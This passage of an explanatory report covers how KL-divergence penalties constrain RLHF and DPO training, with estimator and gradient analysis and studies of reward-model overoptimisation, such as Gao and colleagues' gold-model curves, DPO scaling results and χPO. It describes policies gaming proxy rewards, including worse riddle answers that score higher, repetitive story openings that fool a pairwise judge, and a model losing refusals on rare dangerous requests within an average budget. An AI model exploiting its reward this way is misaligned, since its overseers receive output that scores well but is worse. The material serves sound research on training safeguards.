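### What a budget rules out

A divergence budget limits how much a policy can change its mind about a particular answer. If the reference model gives an answer with probability q and the policy gives it with probability p, the divergence is at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

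This holds even if thousands of differently worded responses express the same answer, because grouping responses cannot increase a KL divergence. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the formula to study how far a company can shift the recommendations of a commercial model it has bought, but the same arithmetic applies to training.

| Probability of the answer under the reference model | Divergence needed to cut it to 50% (nats) |
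|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.61 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 |

With a budget of 0.5 nats on a prompt, a policy can't stop favouring an answer that the reference model gives 90% of the time, even if every annotator rejects it. A budget that prevents the policy from exploiting the reward model can therefore also prevent it from correcting a mistake the reference model makes confidently.

An average budget protects much less against changes on rare prompts. Cutting the probability of an answer from 99.9% to 50% on one prompt in a hundred adds only 0.028 nats to the average divergence. The model could therefore stop reliably refusing a rare type of dangerous request while staying well within a budget of 0.5 nats. Developers who care about such requests need to measure the divergence on them separately.

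### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate the divergence from responses that the policy generates. Let ρ be the probability of a sampled response under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The common estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3, are

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The first is the definition of the divergence applied to one sample. Its average is correct, but a single value can be negative although the divergence cannot. The third, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds ρ − 1 to the first. This leaves the average unchanged, because ρ averages 1 over the policy's responses, and it makes every value non-negative. For the policy with β = 1 in the example, whose true divergence is 0.30, the estimators give:

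| Sampled response | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Here k3 is the best estimator, since it has the right average and varies least. But it becomes unreliable when the policy rarely gives a response that the reference model often gave. At β = 0.25, the policy gives the first response once in 525 samples, and k3 for that sample is 308. The other samples average 1.44, so a developer who draws a few dozen will usually get an estimate well below the true value of 2.02.

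Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found a similar problem in practice. They trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. When each estimate used one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability and its high variance to rare negative reviews, which had been much more probable before training.

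Their alternative uses the probabilities that the model already computes for every possible next token at each position in a sampled response. It calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adds up these values over the response. This estimate is never negative, is correct on average, and never has higher variance than k1. In the test, it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

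The better estimate also helped training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with it and 18 with k1, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best available trade-off between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the better estimate.

### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

An estimator with the correct average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward, as in PPO, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating the estimate does not generally give the gradient of the divergence, because it leaves out how changing the weights changes which responses the policy samples.

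The gradient of k1 is ∇log π(y|x), which averages to zero over the policy's own responses because probabilities always add up to 1. Whatever β is, a k1 penalty in the loss therefore does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference model, and only adds noise.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

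| Estimator and where it goes | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | That of the reversed KL divergence at each token | Stable |

Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO normally does, gave stable training, but putting k1 in the reward gave better models. With β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen 6% higher relative accuracy on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Because an answer checker supplied the rewards, the experiments provide little evidence of how the choice affects exploitation of a learned reward model.

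Two other papers, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), show that k2 in the loss has the correct gradient for each token's divergence even though its value is wrong. The second paper combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that all four combinations in the table are biased when the samples come from an older version, as they do in many large training systems.

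A reported β is hard to interpret without knowing which KL estimator was used and whether it was placed in the reward or the loss. Depending on those choices, a β of 0.1 can give the intended penalty, a penalty on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, or no effective penalty.

### Tokens, responses and direction

The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so per-token figures are much smaller than per-response ones. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 nats per token is lower, but it adds up to 75 nats over a 500-token response. Longer responses therefore get less divergence per token under a fixed budget per response, and more total divergence under a fixed average per token.

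Capping the divergence at every token separately is stricter still. For the reference model that names Cyril Ramaphosa one time in five, a policy that always names him diverges from it by 1.61 nats, nearly all of them at the name. Over a 50-token answer, that averages 0.03 nats per token, well under an average limit of 0.15, but a limit of 0.15 at each token would forbid it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), whose method steers a frozen model one token at a time, similarly describes its token-level formulation as more restrictive than the whole-response one behind RLHF and DPO.

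Reversing the direction of the divergence changes which shifts in probability it penalises most. In the example, KL(π ‖ π_ref) can't exceed 2.30 nats. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 0.27 at β = 1, 1.11 at β = 0.5 and 3.75 at β = 0.25, and it grows without limit as the first response's probability approaches zero. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n on the reversed divergence. This bound is 12 nats for n = 16 and 992 for n = 1,000, compared with 1.84 and 5.91 in the usual direction. Limiting the usual divergence therefore only weakly protects against a loss of variety.

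### Why β is not a budget in DPO

DPO has a β in its loss, but this β doesn't set a maximum divergence. Let h be the increase in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours one response, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest at

h = log[p/(1 − p)] / β.

When all the labels agree, p = 1 and no finite h is large enough, whatever β is.

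One-sided labels are also normal, because most datasets have a single label per pair, or one label combined from several annotators, so every pair looks unanimous. Even if 80% of people prefer a response, three independent annotators will all agree 52% of the time. In RLHF, a separate reward model usually smooths out these one-sided labels because it cannot fit every label perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the loss of this smoothing as a reason DPO can end up with too little regularisation and give the same response every time.

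Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to prevent this. Instead of a reward that can grow without limit, IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the KL divergence. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ideal policy never has a divergence above 1/β. The loss on one pair becomes

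( h − 1/(2β) )².

This is lowest at a fixed margin and rises again if the policy goes past it. With mixed labels, the best margin is (p − ½)/β. The two methods compare as follows at β = 0.1.

| Share of labels favouring the response | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

A few hundred labels could hardly distinguish 99% agreement from 100%, yet the difference between them is infinite under DPO, compared with 0.1 under IPO. In a small synthetic test by Azar and colleagues, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarises, DPO overfitted and IPO did not. In the number puzzle tests in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), DPO needed a large β to remain stable, while IPO worked similarly across the β values tried.

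But IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the odds between the two responses in each pair, so both responses can become much less likely and the policy can move a long way from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism and reports that both DPO and IPO made models worse at mathematics and common-sense reasoning after training on HH-RLHF, which covers neither. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports overoptimisation with both methods.

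Some methods adjust β during DPO training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, chooses a separate β for each preference pair by estimating how the policy would behave under a slightly larger or smaller one. This changes how strongly each pair affects the policy but does not limit the total divergence. A developer who wants to keep a DPO policy within K nats has to sample responses from it during training, estimate the divergence, and stop or choose an earlier checkpoint when the estimate reaches K.

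## What happens to true quality as the model moves away

To choose a divergence budget, a developer needs to know how true quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the earlier three-response example, true reward peaked at a divergence of about 0.9 nats and then fell. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this pattern extensively in real language models.

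### Replacing people with a gold model

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of responses from the policy, and the response with the higher score was always labelled as better. The researchers kept 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score as the divergence grew.

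One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from n samples.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
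| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer with the highest proxy score was correct by n = 10, but at larger n it was replaced by worse answers with higher proxy scores. Gold scores on a single question fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

### The two curves

The curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. With the gold reward set to zero at the start, the fitted curves are

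- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b have different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, a is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of d when d is close to zero. For reinforcement learning, a is the gold reward at a divergence of one nat, where log d is zero. In both formulas, b sets how quickly the gains shrink and then reverse.

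Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at 0.80 with best-of-150 (about 4 nats). It falls to 0.60 at best-of-22,000 (9 nats) and reaches zero only at best-of-24-million (16 nats). Few developers will ever draw enough samples to reduce gold reward seriously, but reinforcement learning has no such natural limit on how far the model moves.

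Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It was the best of several they tried, but it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with a finite slope extrapolated much worse.

The two methods use very different amounts of divergence, but they look more alike at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first gave less gold reward for the same proxy reward, but later reached a higher peak.

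### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen to a reward model.

One is noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. For every extra point of proxy reward, the expected gold reward rises by

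Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(error) ).

If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The results are disappointing, but quality never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline in the second half of the curve.

The other cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far beyond the length at which this was true. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the fall, and so of b, while noise mostly lowers a. They did not vary the two causes separately, so this is their interpretation of the curves.

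The effect of the reward model's size is consistent with this interpretation. With larger reward models, b fell smoothly for both methods, while in reinforcement learning a single value of a worked for every size. On this reading, larger reward models remain reliable further from the starting point.

### How the reward model's data change the curve

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance (a loss of log 2, or about 0.693), and optimising against them hardly improved the policy. Repeating the data made little difference. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

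The figure of 2,000 comparisons is not a general minimum. One would expect larger models to need fewer. Gao and colleagues did not find this, but they mention that other OpenAI results disagreed with theirs, so their finding may be an artefact of the set-up. Human labels would probably raise the threshold, because they contain inconsistencies that the gold model's labels did not, while better pre-trained models would probably lower it.

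Collecting the comparisons in rounds should also help, because each new reward model learns from the current policy's responses. The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same a and b every time, and the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), for a total of

d(a − b log d + b log k).

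The benefit of k rounds over a single round is b d log k. The second round adds 0.69 b d, the third 0.41 b d and the fourth 0.29 b d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. This roughly matches the formula, although the formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, and some runs instead restarted from the SFT model each time. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest. Each round supplied preferences on only 1,000 prompts, so part of the advantage may come from having enough data.

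### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty because they found that the penalty's weight, β, did not affect the gold reward at a given divergence. They tested this with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger β only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, and a developer could have had the same result by training without a penalty and stopping at that point.

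The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected, since penalising divergence discourages changes to the policy that don't increase the proxy reward. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly kept PPO's default settings. PPO's own limit on step size, which applied even in their runs with β = 0, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. They also always measured the penalty from the same fixed model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time, so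 a penalty with resets evidently does more than set a stopping point.

### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and a different group of colleagues tested whether this lets it escape the problem. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss on a pair drops to zero once the margin reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

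With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. In the loosely constrained runs, most models performed best after 25% of the data and got worse as training continued. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so single results are uncertain, but this pattern appeared in many separate runs.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their curve. The data therefore show that quality rises and then falls, but they are not enough to determine which formula is right.

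IPO did better than the other two losses, as expected from its design. It generally reached lower divergences at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation. The smaller models still got worse at high divergences.

Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly was related to its win rate. As the probability of the chosen responses fell, the win rate first rose and then declined, so a drop in that probability did not by itself indicate a falling win rate.

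#### Length under a tight budget

The researchers also measured how well length alone predicted log(π/π_ref), the change in a response's log-probability. Length predicted it best in the 1-billion-parameter model and, at every model size, in runs with small divergence budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small budget relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses.

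A tight regularisation budget may be poor protection against a length bias in the labels, because the policy moves less overall but a larger share of that movement may be changes in length. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with a direct length penalty still overoptimised, possibly more than without the penalty.

### Why DPO can overoptimise

In RLHF, the policy generates unfamiliar responses, and the reward model overrates some of them. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no responses during training, so any loss of quality there needs another explanation.

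The 2024 paper attributes the problem to the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss stays the same when the compared responses all lose probability in the same proportion. Suppose one annotator prefers the first of three responses to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. A policy that gives each of the first two half the time has the same loss as one that nearly always gives the third and splits the rest equally between the first two. An RLHF policy that drifted towards the third response would generate it during training, and the KL penalty would count against it. DPO doesn't generate responses during training, so it applies no such penalty.

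The researchers checked this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree, with three options at each step. They trained it on a single preference between two paths to exaggerate the shortage of data. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a lot of probability to paths outside the data, though results varied considerably between runs.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, add that the restraint built into DPO weakens as the policy moves. Let h again be the increase in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Near the start of training, where h is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

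log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The second term rewards a wider margin, and the third discourages large margins. If the current policy generated the responses, the third term has, on average, the same effect as a KL penalty. If the reference model generated them, this holds only while the two models are close. Once they move apart, the term restrains the policy only on responses that the reference model tends to generate, and can even push probability towards other responses.

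Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using labels from a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The researchers then weighted each pair by how probable its two responses were under the current policy compared with the reference model, and capped the weights. DPO with these weights did not decline and settled at a divergence of about 30 nats.

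This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. As training makes both responses in a pair less likely, the pair's weight shrinks, so learning slows by itself. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, which might have prevented the decline whatever its cause.

### Usable budgets differ between models

If the safe amount of movement were the same for every model, a developer could find it with less compute by experimenting on a small one. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that it is similar across model sizes. Their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than their 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. They tested only these two policy sizes.

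The Pythia results are less encouraging. With direct training, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did at the same β, and it began to overoptimise almost at once. However, a DPO policy also acts as the reward model, so increasing the size of one increases the size of the other.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model to train Pythia models of the same three sizes to summarise posts. In some runs they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and involves no reference model.

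Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty, but every model trained at that rate with the entropy bonus overoptimised. At 10⁻⁷ with the bonus, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed with all six sizes of bonus, and it did so again at half that rate. Its divergence was similar to that of the stable 1-billion-parameter model, so divergence alone did not determine whether a model collapsed.

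This is partly because two policies with equal divergences can differ greatly in how their writing has changed. But the middle size did worst, which is odd and may be partly due to chance, since Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once.

The comparison also shows why a KL penalty is useful even if it only acts like early stopping. As the policy drifts, the penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus grows as the probability of each response shrinks, so it can reward the drift. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the stable runs did about as well without the bonus, which suggests that the low learning rate had kept them stable.

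### Tests on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the most recent large test. It trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs and a judge labels them. The judges were also Qwen3 models and had learned from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from Reddit votes on stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

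The researchers rated each policy on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. In one run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. At those ratings, the training judge would prefer the later policy's story about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time.

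With the same reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating at about step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size in 2022, but they compared policies by divergence rather than by training step, and a larger policy may diverge more in each step.

Earlier work also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust. In the Qwen3 experiments, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs, but the judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge also gives only a verdict, so it may share their biases. A different Qwen3 model preferred the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear difference.

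A weak penalty did no visible harm in these experiments. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, so the stronger penalty prevented most of the available improvement. Gold ratings could still fall as the model moves further away, since the runs may have ended before reaching the peak.

The gold rating could not detect repetition across the whole set of stories, because the judge saw only two at a time. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

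The table shows which findings have support from newer models. A dash means that none of the studies above repeated the test on one.

| Finding | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality peaks and then falls when the policy trains on its own responses | GPT-3, Pythia | Qwen3, in some runs |
| The same happens with a fixed set of pairs | Pythia | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B |
| Loosely constrained direct training peaks early | Pythia, at 25% of the data | Llama 3.2 3B, at 30–40% |
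| Reward models are near chance below about 2,000 comparisons | GPT-3 | – |
| A fixed KL penalty acts like early stopping | GPT-3 | – |
| Length explains more of the movement under a tight budget | Pythia | – |
| The same divergence is safe at one model size and harmful at another | Pythia | – |

The Qwen3 experiments varied β and tracked a gold rating, so they could have tested the early-stopping result. But the surviving divergence records had been smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues chose not to use them to fit a curve or set a safe limit.

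## Coverage and penalties stricter than KL divergence

Preference pairs can cover the responses favoured by one policy much better than those favoured by another, even when both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient, and some have designed training methods based on it, including χPO, a one-line change to DPO.

### Measuring coverage

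Suppose the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. For one prompt, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) × [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

A policy's coverage coefficient is the expected ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, over responses sampled from the policy. KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the same ratio. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, and a higher value means worse coverage.

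In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1, the optimal policy's probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so its coefficient is 0.28²/0.6 + 0.38²/0.3 + 0.34²/0.1, or about 1.8.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal at β = 1 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Optimal at β = 0.5 | 1.06 | 4.6 |
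| Optimal at β = 0.25 | 2.02 | 9.0 |
| Always the third response | 2.30 | 10 |

The coefficient is useful because it limits how wrong the learned reward can be on a new policy's responses. Averaging an error over the policy's responses is the same as averaging it over the reference model's responses with each one weighted by the ratio π/π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √( C(π) × mean squared error under π_ref ).

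If the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.13 for the policy with β = 1 and 0.32 for the policy that always gives the third response. For a policy with a coefficient of 10,000, the limit is 10, which is too high to be useful.

### Covering one good policy or every policy

Theoretical guarantees for preference training typically bound how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short of a comparison policy's. The bound is proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of pairs. In a single-policy guarantee, C is the comparison policy's coefficient. In an all-policy guarantee, C is the largest coefficient of any policy the network can represent.

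Suppose a good policy has a coefficient of 10, but the network could also learn to always give a response that the reference model writes one time in a million, which is a policy with a coefficient of a million. The all-policy guarantee then requires 100,000 times as many pairs as the single-policy guarantee for the same result, even if nobody wants the second policy. A single-policy guarantee also ensures that training does little harm, because the trained policy can be compared with the reference model, whose coefficient is only 1.

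The usual way to get a single-policy guarantee is pessimism, or using a low estimate of value where data are scarce. Suppose one response won 3 of 4 comparisons and another won 700 of 1,000. The first has the higher win rate, 75% against 70%. If a pessimistic method subtracts two standard errors, the scores become 32% and 67%, so it ranks the second response higher.

### Why KL divergence may be too weak

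Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) make the case against KL divergence in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, first released in 2024. They ask whether overoptimisation happens because the preference pairs contain too little information or because algorithms use that information badly. They attribute it to the algorithm whenever the pairs cover a good policy but training produces a worse one.

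A KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The table shows the penalty for a model that gives one rare response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

| Reference probability of the response | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 10,000 |
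| 1 in a billion | 1.75 | 10 million |

Each step down makes the response a thousand times rarer in the data but adds only 0.69 nats. If a reward model overrates such a response by a few points, the extra reward can easily outweigh the added divergence.

### Replacing the logarithm

χPO penalises the coverage coefficient as well as the KL divergence. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Many divergences are the average of some convex function f(z) over the reference model's responses. If a policy maximises reward minus β times such a divergence, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − βf′(z) must be the same for every response, so

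r(x, y) = β f′(z) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

For KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives the logarithm in DPO. For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. This divergence equals ½(C − 1), where C is the coverage coefficient.

The chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation no longer holds. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two divergences. The logarithm falls without limit as z approaches zero, which keeps every probability positive. The constants cancel within a pair, as in DPO, leaving the loss

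−log σ( βφ(z⁺) − βφ(z⁻) ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

χPO also clips the difference inside σ to twice the largest possible reward in either direction.

Ignoring normalisation, a response's reward changes its probability by these factors:

| Reward | Under KL divergence | Under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10β | 22,000 | 7.9 |
| 20β | 485 million | 17 |

For high rewards, the factor multiplying a response's probability under the reference model grows exponentially with the reward under KL divergence, but roughly in proportion to it under χPO. For very low rewards, the response's probability shrinks in nearly the same way under both penalties.

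Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four possible answers. With 1,000 preference pairs, the reference model gives a plain answer half the time, each of two rare answers, A and B, once in 2,000 times, and a bad answer the rest of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for the plain answer, 1 for A, and 0 for B and the bad answer. The reward model can only be the true function or one that swaps the rewards of A and B. There is about a 14% chance that neither A nor B appears in the data, in which case both functions fit equally well and training may pick the wrong one.

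The plain answer is still well covered, because a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of 2. The table shows what happens if each method uses the wrong reward function.

| β | KL: share of answer B | KL: true reward | χPO: share of answer B | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

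At β = 0.05, the KL policy cuts the probability of the plain answer from 50% to 4%, although the plain answer is the best in the data. This is another way DPO can make chosen responses less likely. At β = 0.2, χPO does worse than the KL policy because χPO's combined penalty is too strict.

With the best β, about 0.15, the KL policy reaches 0.47, so this example alone is not a serious failure. The proof adds a second prompt where the rewards are close together and only a small β can separate them. No single β then works well for both prompts, and DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log N, while χPO's shrinks with 1/√N. Going from a thousand pairs to a million halves 1/log N and divides 1/√N by about 32. The example is designed to make DPO fail, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

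### The guarantee and its assumptions

For a comparison policy π*, a suitable β limits χPO's shortfall in true reward, with high probability, to a constant times

V e^(2R) √( C(π*) log M / N ).

Here R is the largest possible reward, M is the number of policies the network can represent, and V is the largest difference in βφ(z) between two responses under any of those policies. Five assumptions matter:

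- The reference model wrote both responses in every pair.
- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- The network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- V is finite.
- Training finds the policy with the lowest loss.

The formula describes how the shortfall changes with more data, but it can't give a realistic number of pairs. If R = 5, the factor e^(2R) alone is about 22,000. The coverage coefficient is also never smaller than e to the power of the KL divergence, so it is at least 22,000 for any policy 10 nats from the reference model.

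The right β is also hard to find because it depends on the comparison policy's coverage, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues can still choose β in advance without knowing the coverage, but the limit then grows with C instead of √C.

They also prove that the Bradley-Terry assumption is necessary in some form. If preferences can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no algorithm can guarantee a good result from single-policy coverage alone.

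### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

A second argument against relying on KL divergence is that it may not stop a policy from exploiting rare but enormous reward errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

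The policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time but occasionally gives a response with a huge reward. It can raise the average reward by about 10 if a fraction 10/t of its responses have rewards above t. The table compares a heavy tail, where rewards above t have probability 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where they have probability e^(−t).

| Reward threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) | Coverage coefficient, heavy tail |
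|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100 million |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, more extreme exploitation requires less KL divergence. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true quality is no better than before training. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β can instead raise true quality without limit.

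Kwa and colleagues leave open whether a different penalty would prevent the problem. The last column suggests that limiting coverage often would. By the same inequality as before, a policy can raise the average error by at most √((C − 1) × the variance of the error), so capping C bounds the increase whenever that variance is finite.

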